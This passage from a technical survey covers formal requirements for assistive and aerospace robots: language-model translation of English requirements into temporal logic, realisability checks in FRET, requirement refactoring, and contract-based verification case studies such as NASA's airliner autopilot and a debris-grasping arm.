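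The researchers calibrate the system on 200 tasks whose formulas they already know. For each task, they record the lowest share of valid replies that the correct answer received at any step from either of two models. For a 99% target, the second-lowest of these 200 values becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the system keeps every answer that appears in at least three of the ten valid replies.

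If one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it also queries DeepSeek-V3 and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold for both models. If there are still several, a user chooses between them. If none is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

With α for the accepted failure rate, φ for the formula and ξ for the task, Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that:

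P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

For a 99% target, α is 0.01. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that the user always picks the right answer when it is among the options.

In the tests with a 99% target, 99.24% of translations were correct. The user had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model. The researchers drew 20 test tasks ten times, so one more failure would lower the accuracy by about half a percentage point.

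These tasks were much more explicit than most dressing requirements. In a typical task, the robot must pick up a bottle from a certain kitchen but never enter a certain living room, and it has only four actions. Dressing requirements would need their own calibration tasks with trusted formulas, which experts would have to write first.

The guarantee also depends on a demanding assumption about the user, who must choose correctly between pieces of a temporal-logic formula. Studies by Greenman and colleagues and by Siu and colleagues showed that people often misread these. If a physiotherapist picks the wrong operator, the guarantee no longer applies.

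Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the interpretation used in calibration. One task tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a street "while" delivering a package. The researchers found two ways to read this instruction, each with a different formula, and counted only the one they had intended as correct. They warn that performance may suffer if users interpret such sentences differently from the people who calibrated the system.

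### FRETISH as a halfway point

A model could also translate English into FRETISH, and FRET would then generate the formula. Mavridou and colleagues discuss this use of structured language as an intermediate step. The model would only have to fill in the FRETISH fields, and a domain expert could read the result.

The Req2LTL experiments offer indirect support. When Ma and colleagues removed the intermediate tree and had GPT-4o write LTL directly, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 65.2%. When they kept the tree but had the model generate it all at once, accuracy fell to 58.9%. This suggests that an intermediate structure helps most when the model builds it step by step. However, FRETISH is a different structure, and none of the four studies in the table tested translation into it.

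FRETISH would not prevent every error, because a model could still copy the "if" from the English sentence and get the weaker "upon" formula. The prompt could require the model to choose between "upon" and "whenever" and to give a trace on which the two differ, so that the expert can check the choice.

### Whether a model can replace the domain expert

Part of formalisation is translation, and language models already do much of it. Req2LTL produced correct first drafts for 99 of the 112 aerospace requirements. A project could reasonably have a model write the drafts and formal-methods specialists check them.

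The domain expert supplies information that the requirement leaves out. Chakraborty and colleagues relied on their expert to turn "timely" into 30 seconds. A language model could guess the same figure correctly, but nothing in the requirement makes 30 a better choice than 10 or 60. Even a more capable model would still have to guess if it saw only the requirement.

Req2LTL's remaining errors fit this argument. Its structure eliminated the mistakes in logic and nesting, and all 13 wrong formulas came from ambiguous wording or missing context. One requirement was that a control system start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", and someone who knew the system had to change it to "next". People used the diagrams to correct all 13 formulas within ten minutes, so the expert's contribution was brief but necessary.

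Besides the requirement itself, a language model could read the hazard analysis, safety standards and records of earlier trials, and find a deadline that the expert had forgotten. It could also list every vague word, even in a long document, and generate a question about each one. A well-supported figure from a trial report may be better evidence than one expert's memory.

This is a good argument for using models to prepare the expert's work, but the studies here tested only parts of it. The nl2spec scores show that users' corrections can greatly improve a model's formulas, which supports keeping people involved. Sundarsingh and colleagues measured how often their system requests help, but it does so when several answers pass its threshold, which may not happen when a fact is missing. If all ten replies translate "timely" as "eventually", the system accepts that translation without requesting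 help. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, which generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user traces that distinguish them. This can help the user find the right reading only if it is among those generated. None of these results shows how many gaps a model would find in a set like the dressing requirements, or how often its documents would contain the answer.

Some gaps also require a decision, such as how long a user should have to tolerate a caught sleeve. A language model can list the options and their consequences, but nobody can determine from a trial report what that user will accept.

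For now, the safest instruction is to forbid the model to fill in missing values without a source, because a reviewer cannot tell an invented "30 seconds" from one that an expert chose. The model can write "within *correctionTimeMax*" instead, much as the engine requirements used *settlingTimeMax*, and attach a question for the expert. If it finds a figure in a document, it should cite the passage so that the expert can check whether the figure came from a similar robot and similar users.

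## Whether one system can meet all the requirements

Experts and translators mostly work on one requirement at a time, but a robot has to meet all of them together. Two requirements can each be sensible and correctly formalised and still leave the robot with no action that satisfies both.

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them, and LTLGuard's checker searches for such a trace. This is a weak test for a robot, because the trace it finds may satisfy the requirements only because of how the user behaves in it. A set is realisable if some system could meet all the requirements whatever its environment does within the stated assumptions. The environment is everything the system does not control, such as the user, the garment and the noise in the room.

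### Consistent but impossible

Suppose a dressing robot has two requirements about warning a carer that the user is about to move:

- No missed warnings: if the user moves at the next step, the robot gives a warning now.
- No false alarms: if the robot gives a warning now, the user moves at the next step.

With U for *user moves* and W for *warning given*, these are G(X U → W) and G(W → X U). They are consistent, since a trace satisfies both if the user moves only at step 4 and the robot warns only at step 3. Every pattern of movements has a matching pattern of warnings. But the robot must decide whether to warn at step 3 before it knows whether the user will move at step 4. If it warns, the user can keep still, and if it stays silent, the user can move. No robot can therefore meet both requirements, although it can meet the first alone by always warning, or the second alone by never warning.

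A realisability check treats this question as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, and the system then chooses the outputs. Katis (2022) divides control this way in *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*. The system loses if it ever breaks a requirement, and the requirements are realisable if the system has a strategy that never loses. A user who fidgets at a bad moment has the same effect as a hostile opponent.

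Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, call a state viable if the system can keep going from it for ever. With *s* for the current state, *a* for the inputs and *s*′ for the next state, their definition amounts to:

Viable(*s*) = ∀*a* [allowed(*s*, *a*) → ∃*s*′ (correct(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ∧ Viable(*s*′))]

A state is viable if, for every input that the assumptions allow (∀), there is some next state (∃) that meets the requirements and is also viable. The set of requirements is realisable if at least one viable state meets the requirements for the first step. Consistency would require a suitable next state for only one allowed input at each step, rather than for all of them.

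The definition of a viable state refers to itself, so a solver can begin by treating every state as viable. It first removes the states where some input leaves the system with no correct response. It then removes the states from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. If the requirements contain numerical variables, there may be infinitely many states, and no algorithm can decide every case.

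### How FRET looks for a conflict

Smaller sets are easier to check, so FRET first tries to split the requirements:

1. The engineer marks each variable as an input or an output.
2. FRET links any two requirements that mention the same output. Requirements joined by a chain of links form a connected group.
3. A solver, such as Kind 2, checks each group.
4. If a group is unrealisable, FRET tries leaving requirements out until it has a minimal conflict, which would disappear if any one of its members did. It also shows a trace on which the system loses.

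Requirements in different groups may share inputs, because two controllers can read the same button without interfering with each other. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues proved that the whole set is realisable exactly when every group is, as long as the same assumptions about the inputs apply to all the groups. If one group instead assumes a sensor reading above 0 and another assumes a reading below 3, a reading of 5 violates the combined assumptions, so the whole set requires nothing in response. The first group on its own would still require a response, so checking it separately could reveal a problem that the whole set does not have.

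Their small example is the controller of a liquid mixer, which has 12 requirements. FRET divided these into six groups and found that one group, which contains three requirements about the same valve, was unrealisable. Pressing "start" must open the valve unless the liquid has reached a certain level, and pressing the emergency button must close it. If someone presses both at once while the tank is empty, the valve would have to be both open and closed. Lúcio and colleagues had already used EARS-CTRL to find this conflict. Three of the mixer's other requirements stop applying when someone presses the emergency button, but the "start" requirement lacks that exception.

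### The confirmation conflict

FRET found a similar conflict in the dressing requirements that Chakraborty and colleagues formalised. It concerns spoken commands:

- C02_a: "Whenever *ambiguity present* or *risk present* Robot shall immediately satisfy *confirm command*."
- S02: "Whenever *speech commands incomplete* Robot shall before *confirm command* satisfy *use multiple modalities*."

Modalities are input channels, such as speech and touch. S02 also has a probability of more than 0.9, which the check leaves out. With A for *ambiguity or risk present*, I for *speech commands incomplete*, M for *use multiple modalities* and C for *confirm command*, the formulas are:

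C02_a: G(A → C)

S02: G(I → (M R ¬C))

As in R77, the release operator forbids confirmation up to and including the first step at which the robot uses several channels.

To win, the environment only has to make A and I true at the same step. For example, the user might say "Put on the other…" just as a door slams, so that the command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The robot then has four possible responses:

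| Robot's response at that step | C02_a | S02 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms, using several channels | Met | Violated |
| Confirms, using speech alone | Met | Violated |
| Uses several channels without confirming | Violated | Met |
| Does neither | Violated | Not yet violated |

The two requirements are still consistent, because both hold on a trace where the user always speaks clearly. C02_a conflicts in the same way with S03_b, which has the same form as S02 but applies when background noise is overpowering.

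Chakraborty and colleagues propose a new version of C02_a that keeps the old condition but requires the robot to use several channels before confirming the command. They repeated the check with this version but do not report the outcome.

The new version of C02_a removes the conflict between these three requirements, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies them all. But it no longer requires the robot to confirm a risky command. It only limits when the robot may confirm one, which means the robot could carry out the command without confirmation. Two other requirements from the same hazard, on validating commands and preventing unsafe ones, might rule this out.

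Another problem is that the word "whenever" applies the new requirement at every step where there is a risk, so the robot cannot confirm at any of those steps. If the risk lies in the command itself, using more channels does not remove it, so the robot can never confirm.

The conflict may also arise because the name *confirm command* covers two events. In C02_a it could mean that the robot asks the user to confirm, and in S02 that the robot accepts the command as confirmed. If each event had its own proposition, the robot could ask at once, collect the answer by voice and touch, and then accept the command. FRET cannot detect this double meaning, so the domain expert would have to say which meaning each requirement needs.

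### One correction, several requirements

Suppose the expert says that confirmation is a single event, that it must still happen, and that it may take two seconds. The engineer changes "immediately" in C02_a to "within 2 seconds". This is not enough, because S02 forbids confirmation while the speech is incomplete, and the environment can keep it incomplete for more than two seconds.

Changing "whenever" to "upon" in S02 solves this for the pair, provided that two seconds is at least one step. The robot uses several channels when the problem begins and can confirm one step later. S03_b needs the same change, but that gives the environment a new way to win. It can make the speech incomplete at odd-numbered steps and the noise overpowering at even-numbered steps. A new problem then begins at every step and forbids confirmation at that step.

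Combining S02 and S03_b first works better. As long as both use "whenever", a single requirement that begins "Whenever the speech is incomplete or the noise is overpowering" has the same meaning as the two separate ones. If the engineer then changes its "whenever" to "upon", the alternating problems count as one long problem that begins at step 1, and the robot can confirm at step 2. However, if a second problem begins before the first has cleared, the robot is not required to use other channels again. The expert has to decide whether that is acceptable.

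Combining the two requirements while they still say "whenever" is an example of refactoring, a programmers' term for reorganising something without changing what it does. Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, adapted four refactorings to FRETISH: extracting part of a requirement, renaming a requirement, moving a definition, and merging one requirement into another. The researchers needed them for the aircraft engine controller, where the phrase "sensor faults" appears in four of the company's requirements and its definition in eight of the more detailed ones, so every correction to the definition meant editing all eight.

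To extract a definition, the engineer creates a new requirement with a descriptive name, copies the definition into it, replaces the original text with the name, and checks that the behaviour is the same. A program tests whether the old and new formulas are equivalent by looking for a trace that satisfies only one of them. *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements* (2022) compares this check to the "compile and test" step in programming, which earlier methods for refactoring natural-language requirements lacked.

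An example from Luckcuck and colleagues shows why the check is necessary. They move the condition that a sensor reading is out of range into a new requirement, which sets a flag. The original requirement then says that if the flag is set, the system shall mark the sensor as invalid. Read literally, the new requirement does not require the system to clear the flag when the reading returns to normal. In FRETISH, "if" means "upon", so a flag that is always set triggers the original requirement only once, at the start, and a later sensor failure triggers nothing. The researchers intend the flag to be set only while the reading is out of range, but the FRETISH does not state this.

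On the engine requirements, the researchers report a marked drop in repeated definitions and a slight drop in the number of requirements. Mu-FRET, which Luckcuck, Sheridan and colleagues described in 2026, adds refactoring to FRET. According to VALU3S, the tool extracts the chosen part of a requirement and formally verifies that the behaviour is unchanged. For S02 and S03_b, such a check would approve the combined requirement as long as it uses "whenever". If the engineer had switched to "upon" before combining them, the check would find the alternating trace instead. Chakraborty and colleagues would like to use Mu-FRET for requirements such as R88, which contains the whole of R42, so that a correction to R42 would carry over to R88.

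If a proof shows that the requirements still mean the same thing, they also still contain any mistakes they had before. If the shared definition of a sensor fault is wrong, every requirement that uses it is wrong, although the engineer can now correct them all by fixing that definition.

### The other dressing requirements

Chakraborty and colleagues checked each of their six categories separately.

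| Category | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | Four groups unrealisable at the first step, two timeouts, one solver crash |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | The two confirmation conflicts, and problems at the first step |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | Three problems at the first step, several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | Several problems at the first step |
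| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | No problems found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | No problems found |

The problems at the first step come from the poorly defined starting state. If a requirement needs the garment on its hook but the garment's position is an input, the garment can start on the floor, which violates the requirement before the robot moves. The engineer has to add the assumption that the garment starts on its hook, and someone then has to make sure that it does. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues found a clearer case in a NASA flight control system, where one requirement mentioned only inputs, so no system could guarantee it.

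A timeout leaves open whether the requirements in that group can all be met. Checking by category also means that requirements in different categories are never checked together, even if they share an output. Under S17_a, a safety requirement, the robot must pause its movement if there is a potential collision. Under S16_b, a team capabilities requirement, it must adapt its movement when the user moves. A single fidget by the user could trigger both. Even a joint check would find no conflict unless some requirement stated that the arm cannot pause and adapt its movement at the same time.

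Ten of the 117 requirements include a probability, which the check removes. This does not affect the confirmation conflict, because FRET applies the probability separately at each step where the speech is incomplete, and if the robot confirms at that step, S02 has already failed in every possible future. Elsewhere, removing the probability turns "at least 90% of the time" into "always", so the check could report a conflict that a 90% reliable robot would avoid. Removing an upper limit would be worse, because "with probability at most 0.1, raise a false alarm" would become a requirement to raise one.

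### The Lockheed Martin problems

The aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin published ten problems to test formal tools on realistic flight software. Each has requirements in English and a model in Simulink, a program for designing control systems. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) formalised most of the requirements, using only seven of the 112 field combinations that FRET then had. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues later checked whether these requirements were realisable and published results for six of the problems. The table shows the results from JSyn-vg, the slower but more reliable of their two algorithms.

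| Problem | Requirements | Groups | Whole set | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot of a light aircraft | 13 | 3 | No answer in 12 hours | Two realisable in 9 seconds, no answer for the third |
| Autopilot modes near obstacles | 13 | 3 | Unrealisable, 1,525 seconds | Two unrealisable, 7 seconds in total |
| Control surface settings | 5 | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Neural network | 4 | 1 | Unknown | – |
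| Control loop regulators | 10 | 5 | Realisable, 100 seconds | Realisable, 6 seconds |
| Monitor for redundant signals | 6 | 1 | Realisable, 243 seconds | – |

JSyn, the faster algorithm, reported after three seconds that the signal monitor's requirements were unrealisable. JSyn can be wrong when it reports this, and JSyn-vg showed that the requirements were realisable. Engineers who trusted JSyn's result would have looked for a conflict that did not exist.

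Splitting helped most with the obstacle autopilot, but better solvers may help as much, since a later version needed only 0.6 seconds for those requirements. Neither removes the main cause of the missing answers, which is arithmetic the solvers cannot fully handle, such as multiplying two variables.

Long requirements also slow the check down. NASA's flight control computers had nine requirements, each of which applied the same rule to many variables. JSyn-vg could not finish checking them in 12 hours, even when they were split into groups. When the researchers rewrote them as 79 short requirements, FRET divided them into 38 groups, and JSyn-vg finished in 16 seconds.

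A mode variable that appears in many requirements links them all into one group. An extracted definition could also link requirements if the solver treated its name as another output, so a refactoring that makes requirements easier to maintain might make them harder to check.

### Sets that pass and are still wrong

VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation* lists checks for vacuity and unconstrained outputs as well as realisability. A system meets a requirement vacuously when the requirement's trigger never occurs. Suppose one dressing requirement is that the gripper stay closed in arm-insertion mode, and another is that it stay open in that mode. If the robot controls its own modes, the pair is realisable, because the robot can meet both requirements by never entering arm-insertion mode. An engineer can expose the contradiction by adding a requirement that the robot enter that mode within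 a minute of the user's consent, then repeating the realisability check.

Assumptions can have a similar effect. If the engineer assumes that the user never moves, the two warning requirements become realisable, because a robot that never warns anyone would satisfy them. The result of the check is correct under that assumption, but it doesn't apply to real users, who do move.

A set of requirements is incomplete if it leaves open some behaviour that people care about. The realisability check cannot detect a missing requirement, because removing a requirement can never make a realisable set unrealisable. A search for outputs that no requirement constrains will find the most obvious omissions. It would not find the missing rule for restarting once a lost user is found, because the lost-user requirement constrains the robot's motion, but only until the cameras find the user again.

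A realisable requirement can also be wrong. One of the Lockheed Martin requirements is for an autopilot mode that holds the aircraft at a set roll angle. If the aircraft is rolled by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the target roll angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues needed three attempts to formalise this. They first wrote "if" with two conditions, a roll of more than 30 degrees and *roll hold mode engagement*, and saw in FRET's simulator that the requirement applied only at the step when both became true. The second version applied at every step where both were true, and the final version applies only on entry to the mode.

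Suppose the aircraft enters the mode at 20 degrees and then rolls to 35, and *roll hold mode engagement* stays true throughout. The two earlier versions require a target of 30 degrees when the roll passes 30, but the final version and the English requirement do not. An autopilot could meet any of the three versions, so a realisability check would have passed each version separately.

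## How formal requirements are used to verify a design

A realisability check shows that some system could meet the requirements, and verification then checks whether the proposed robot design does. A model checker could in principle search a model of the whole robot for a trace that breaks a requirement, but a model that includes the cameras, planner, controller and motors usually has too many states to search. Engineers therefore divide each requirement among the components, check the components separately and then prove that the results together imply the original requirement.

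### Contracts and the composition rule

Each component gets a contract, and it owes its guarantee only while its assumption holds. To show that a design meets a requirement, engineers have to establish three things:

1. Each component meets its contract.
2. Each component's assumption follows from the assumptions about the environment and the other components' guarantees.
3. The guarantees and the assumptions about the environment together imply the requirement.

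If all three conditions are true and the reasoning is not circular, the design meets the requirement in every run where the environment behaves as assumed. The second and third involve only the contracts, so engineers can check them before anyone builds a component.

In *Correct-by-construction*, Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019) use sets of values to express part of the second condition. A component must accept every value that its supplier's contract allows. If the tracker may report an elbow up to 2 metres away and the planner accepts only distances up to 1.5 metres, the contracts do not fit, even if every elbow in testing was closer than 1.5 metres. Most research combines existing component contracts. Deriving contracts from a system requirement is still largely manual, though Sun and colleagues automate part of it for a cruise control system.

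The first condition needs separate evidence for every component. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that a composition proof assumes this evidence exists, even though some components may be black boxes. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) use the contracts to guide how they verify each part of a robot's software, by testing or by a formal method.

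### Half a second to stop the arms

The "immediately" in the lost-user requirement leaves no time for any component to react. Suppose the dressing robot runs at 100 steps a second and the expert accepts a delay of half a second. The requirement becomes: "At every step, if tracking is lost now and was lost at each of the previous 50 steps, the arms are still." With L for *tracking lost* and S for *arms still*, this is:

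G(G[0,50] L → F[50,50] S)

Here, L means that the tracker has marked its position for the user as invalid. G[0,50] L means that L holds now and for the next 50 steps, and F[50,50] S means that S holds exactly 50 steps from now. Three components share the delay.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The tracker marks its position as valid or invalid at every step | *Lost* is on if the position is invalid now and was invalid at the previous 6 steps | 6 |
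| Decision logic | *Lost* arrives at the step when the detector sets it | *Hold* is on if *lost* is on now and was on at the previous 3 steps | 3 |
| Motor gate | *Hold* arrives without delay, the arms move at no more than 0.2 m/s, and they brake at no less than 0.5 m/s² | The arms are still if *hold* is on now and was on at the previous 41 steps | 41 |

The gate needs one step to react and 40 to brake. If the position is invalid from step 0 to step 50, the detector keeps *lost* on from step 6 and the decision logic keeps *hold* on from step 9, so the arms have stopped by step 50. The same argument works from any starting step, which proves the requirement.

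The proof depends on how the signals overlap as well as on the total delay. Suppose the engineers had written the first two guarantees with FRETISH's "within", which requires a response at only one step. The detector could then output *lost* for a single step, and the decision logic could respond with a single step of *hold*. The delays would still add up to 50, but the gate's guarantee applies only after 42 consecutive steps of *hold*. The total delay must also include the time signals take to arrive. If each of the two signals takes one step, the arms may need 52 steps, and the design no longer meets the requirement.

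The requirement itself is too weak, because if the cameras find the user for one step in every 50, no loss lasts long enough to require a stop. The decision logic could instead switch *hold* on within three steps of first receiving *lost* and keep it on until the user confirms a restart. The arms would then stop within 50 steps of the start of any loss that lasts at least seven steps, unless the user confirms a restart first.

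The budget also shows where a design change would help. Doubling the detector's speed saves three steps, while halving the arms' top speed saves 20.

The gate still relies on two assumptions, a speed limit and a braking rate. Either another component must guarantee the speed limit or the gate can enforce it. No component can guarantee the braking rate, because a user may be leaning on the arm, so it becomes an assumption about the environment. The detector also relies on the tracker's own marking, which may be wrong.

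### Circular reasoning

In this example, signals pass in only one direction, but many robots also have feedback, which makes the composition rule easier to misuse. Suppose the tracker guarantees an accurate position if the arm moves slowly, because a fast arm blurs the image. The arm controller guarantees slow movement if the position is accurate. Each guarantee supplies the other component's assumption, so the second condition appears to hold. But if the arm is moving fast and the position is wrong, both assumptions are false, so neither component has broken its contract.

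Engineers can repair the argument by stating the tracker's guarantee for each time step. The tracker guarantees an accurate position at step 1, and at each later step if the arm was slow at every earlier step. The accurate position at step 1 makes the arm slow at step 1, so the position is accurate at step 2, and so on for the whole run.

The repair does not work for requirements that something eventually happens. If the planner must eventually send a path after the gripper closes, and the gripper must eventually close after the planner sends a path, both can wait for ever without breaking their contracts, so one of them has to act first.

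### A method for each part

Model checking suits decision logic because it usually works with a few yes-or-no facts. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with one rule to stop if it detects an obstacle and another to follow a path if it detects one. These two facts have only four possible combinations. If the path rule wrongly takes priority, the robot follows the path when it detects both. Dennis says mistakes about simultaneous events are typical of those model checking finds. The method's main weakness is that the number of states grows quickly as engineers add facts.

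Theorem proving suits algorithms that handle numbers or long lists, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it usually takes more skill. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a proof that a ground robot keeps its distance from obstacles, in which the proving software carried out 85% of the steps automatically.

Reachability analysis suits motion control. It calculates every state that a machine could reach from a range of starting states. For example, if an arm starts at 0.15 to 0.2 metres per second and brakes at 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second squared, it travels between 1.9 and 4 centimetres before it stops. For more complicated motion, tools usually calculate a larger set that is certain to contain all the reachable states, so a warning may concern a state that the machine could never reach.

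A runtime monitor compares what happens during a run with a formula. It needs no model of the system, so it is useful for the system's environment and for components that nobody can model adequately. But it checks only the current run, and it uses memory and computing time.

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) combined several methods to verify a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. They added a program that chooses which of several locations the rover visits and avoids any with high radiation.

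| Part | Tool | One property they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | AJPF, a model checker | After the command to drive to a location, the program eventually records that the rover is there |
| Interface with the sensors | Dafny, a program verifier based on theorem proving | The rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the hardware controllers | FDR4, a model checker for communication | Every command to the arm eventually gets a result |
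| Assumptions about the surroundings | ROSMonitoring, a generator of runtime monitors | Conditions count as fine when the wind and radiation readings are both below 5 |

The first property concerns the position the program has recorded, which could be wrong if the rover's wheels slip. Cardoso and colleagues also left linking the four sets of results to future work, so they did not prove a requirement for the whole rover.

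Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover for which researchers did link the results. They wrote a contract for each module and proved that if every available plan needs more battery power than the rover has, the rover will eventually have a plan that leads to the charger, unless there is no route. Their rules for combining contracts use "eventually" for every module, so the battery could run flat before the plan changes. The proof for the goal-choosing module covered only particular positions, although its contract applies to all of them.

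### An airliner's autopilot

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) give a much fuller account of composition in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*. They verified the guidance and control part of NASA's Transport Class Model, a simulation of a twin-engine airliner with about 5,700 Simulink blocks. It had no written requirements. The team started with 88 requirements based on federal regulations, compared them with training manuals for the Boeing 737, and arrived at 20 properties to check.

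One property, G-120, concerns the ability to climb at a set rate within the limits of the engines and airspeed. The team first had to decide whether the limits cap the climb rate or excuse the autopilot from climbing at all, and chose the first meaning. Even then, their tools could not prove the property for the whole controller, although they allowed five hours. They split it into four guarantees:

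- **Mode logic:** climb-angle control is on if the pilot has selected it and is not moving the stick.
- **Mode logic:** altitude control is off unless the pilot has selected it.
- **Altitude controller:** its output is zero when it is off.
- **Climb-angle controller:** when it is on, it pitches the nose up if the commanded angle is above the current one, and down if it is below.

The model adds the altitude controller's output to the commanded climb angle. In the original model, this controller could produce an output even when it was off, which would have changed the climb command. The team also found that a pilot could not override the autopilot on all three axes. They attributed both faults to missing parts of the model, which they added before completing the proofs.

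Of the 20 properties, six needed composition. Three concerned equipment missing from the model, such as spoilers, so the team could not formalise them. The tools proved the remaining 11 directly, in about two seconds each on average.

The proof of G-120 shows only that the controller sends a command in the right direction, so a controller that raised the nose very slightly each time would also pass. The team assumed that the rest of the aircraft would turn the command into a climb, and domain experts confirmed this assumption without a formal proof.

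The work took about three person-months. Finding the properties, relating them to the model and working out the physical assumptions took 1.25 months, while running the verification took 0.2 of a month. Verification was the smallest part of the work and the part that better solvers would shorten. Brat and colleagues had expected to need domain experts but underestimated how much. An aerospace engineer on the team helped to interpret the requirements, match them to signals and identify unwritten assumptions.

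### The aircraft engine controller

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, describe a path from FRETISH to a Simulink design that automates some of these steps:

1. A script extracts the names of components and signals from the design.
2. An engineer matches each name in the FRETISH requirements to one of these components or signals.
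3. FRET translates the requirements into CoCoSpec, a language for writing contracts as Simulink blocks.
4. The engineer adds the contracts to the design, and the model checker Kind 2 looks for a violation.

If Kind 2 finds a counterexample, the team has to decide whether the design or the requirement is wrong. Trying to match each term in a requirement to a signal can also expose undefined terms, such as *tracking pilot commands*.

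The contract for the first engine requirement shows why someone should read the translation as well as run it. The requirement is that the controller meet its control objectives during a sensor fault while it is tracking pilot commands. At each step, the contract is true if the fault and the tracking have never coincided, or if the objectives have held at least once since the two last began to coincide. Kind 2 has to prove this for every step, including the one where the two begin to coincide, so the controller must meet its objectives at that step but may fail to meet them at every later step. An engineer would want nearly the opposite, because a controller needs time to respond to a fault and should then keep the engine within its limits. The team's more detailed requirements beneath this one use "until", which extends the obligation over a period.

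By December 2021, the engine team had only started to generate these contracts. Farrell and colleagues expected that some checks might fail because the model had too many states, in which case they would build a separate model for another tool. The 2021 papers therefore describe how the engine design could be proved, but do not include a finished proof.

### The debris-grasping robot

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe a robotic arm for capturing spent rocket stages, whose developers used both proofs and monitors and tested it on hardware. A camera records the target's engine nozzle as a cloud of points, one program filters the points, and another chooses where to grasp. A controller then moves the arm and gripper.

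The team used Dafny for the two programs that process the points. In Dafny, a programmer specifies what must be true of a function's inputs and outputs, and a theorem prover tries to prove that the code meets this specification. The prover succeeded for every property the team specified. However, the robot runs Python code, so the team had to rewrite the algorithm in Dafny with simplified versions of the Python library functions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a robot's computer normally rounds them.

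Some of the proved guarantees are weak. One requirement is that the program generate "several" possible grasps, but its formula requires only that their number be at least zero, which is always true. Another is that filtering must leave some points. To prove this, the team added a rule to the Dafny model that returns the original point cloud if removing distant points would leave none. The proof succeeds, but the next program may receive only the background points that the filter was supposed to remove.

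Eight of the 20 requirements got runtime monitors, which ROSMonitoring built from FRET's past-time formulas. For the requirement to capture the target at the chosen point, the monitor works like this:

1. While the gripper has not grasped anything, the verdict is "satisfied so far".
2. When the gripper grasps something, the monitor waits for the next message about the gripper's position.
3. If the gripper is near the chosen point, the monitor returns to the first state. If it is not, or if the run ends first, the monitor reports a violation.

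A monitor's verdict of "violated" is final, but a verdict of "satisfied so far" can change until the run ends. The team ran the monitors on recorded logs, so the monitors could not intervene.

To test the monitors, the team reduced the gripping force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. The log recorded the loss of the target right after the low force reading, so a live monitor would have had little time to prevent it. The paper describes only this one injected fault, so it doesn't show how many other faults the monitors would catch.

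The simulated robot met all its requirements, but the physical one at first failed two. Its safety mode did not allow the arm to pull as far as required, and the gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons. The team lowered the minimum pulling distance from 0.3 to 0.2 and changed the required force to a range of 100 to 180 newtons. The paper gives the distances in metres in one place and centimetres in another, and the log that the monitor reads has no units.

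Changing a requirement to match the hardware can be reasonable, because the original figure may have been unrealistic. But the new figure needs its own justification, or the requirement only describes what the machine already does. The team based the force range on experiments and the distance on similar real cases.

Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One required the target to be motionless before contact. This was true in the tests because nobody had set the target moving, but in orbit the robot would have to measure the target's motion.

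### When the surroundings differ from the model

A proof about a model applies to a real robot only while the robot's surroundings satisfy the model's assumptions. Luckcuck calls the difference between the model and reality the "reality gap" and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge outside the system. The usual response is to check that the assumptions hold while the robot runs.

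Dennis reports an experiment with a car's cruise control that tests this reply. The program receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. With no assumptions, the model checker had to consider all 16 combinations each time the car acted, and took 32 minutes to search 4,906 states. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals. This reduced the search to 1,677 states and eight minutes.

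Next, the researchers removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. The faulty program still passed because the assumptions excluded the behaviour that would have exposed the fault. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a runtime monitor correctly reported that an assumption had failed. The researchers had generated the monitor and the model's surroundings from the same description, so both used the same assumptions.

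This is good evidence that a monitor can catch a broken assumption if it can observe the relevant facts. In the dressing robot, a monitor could measure the arms' speed at every step and warn as soon as it exceeded 0.2 metres per second. It could measure the braking rate only once the arms had started to brake, when a warning might come too late. A brake test before each session would detect a worn brake, but it would miss a user leaning on the arm later in the session. A monitor that reads only the tracker's output could not detect that the tracker is following a coat stand rather than a person.

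Some monitors predict violations, which could let the robot prevent them. But prediction requires a model of what the system might do next, so it brings back some of the original problem.

Tests in simulation can close part of the gap. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 software bugs from a robot's field trials. But the debris-grasping robot's limits on force and distance appeared only on the physical machine. Simulation may therefore be better at finding mistakes in the program than mistaken beliefs about the hardware.

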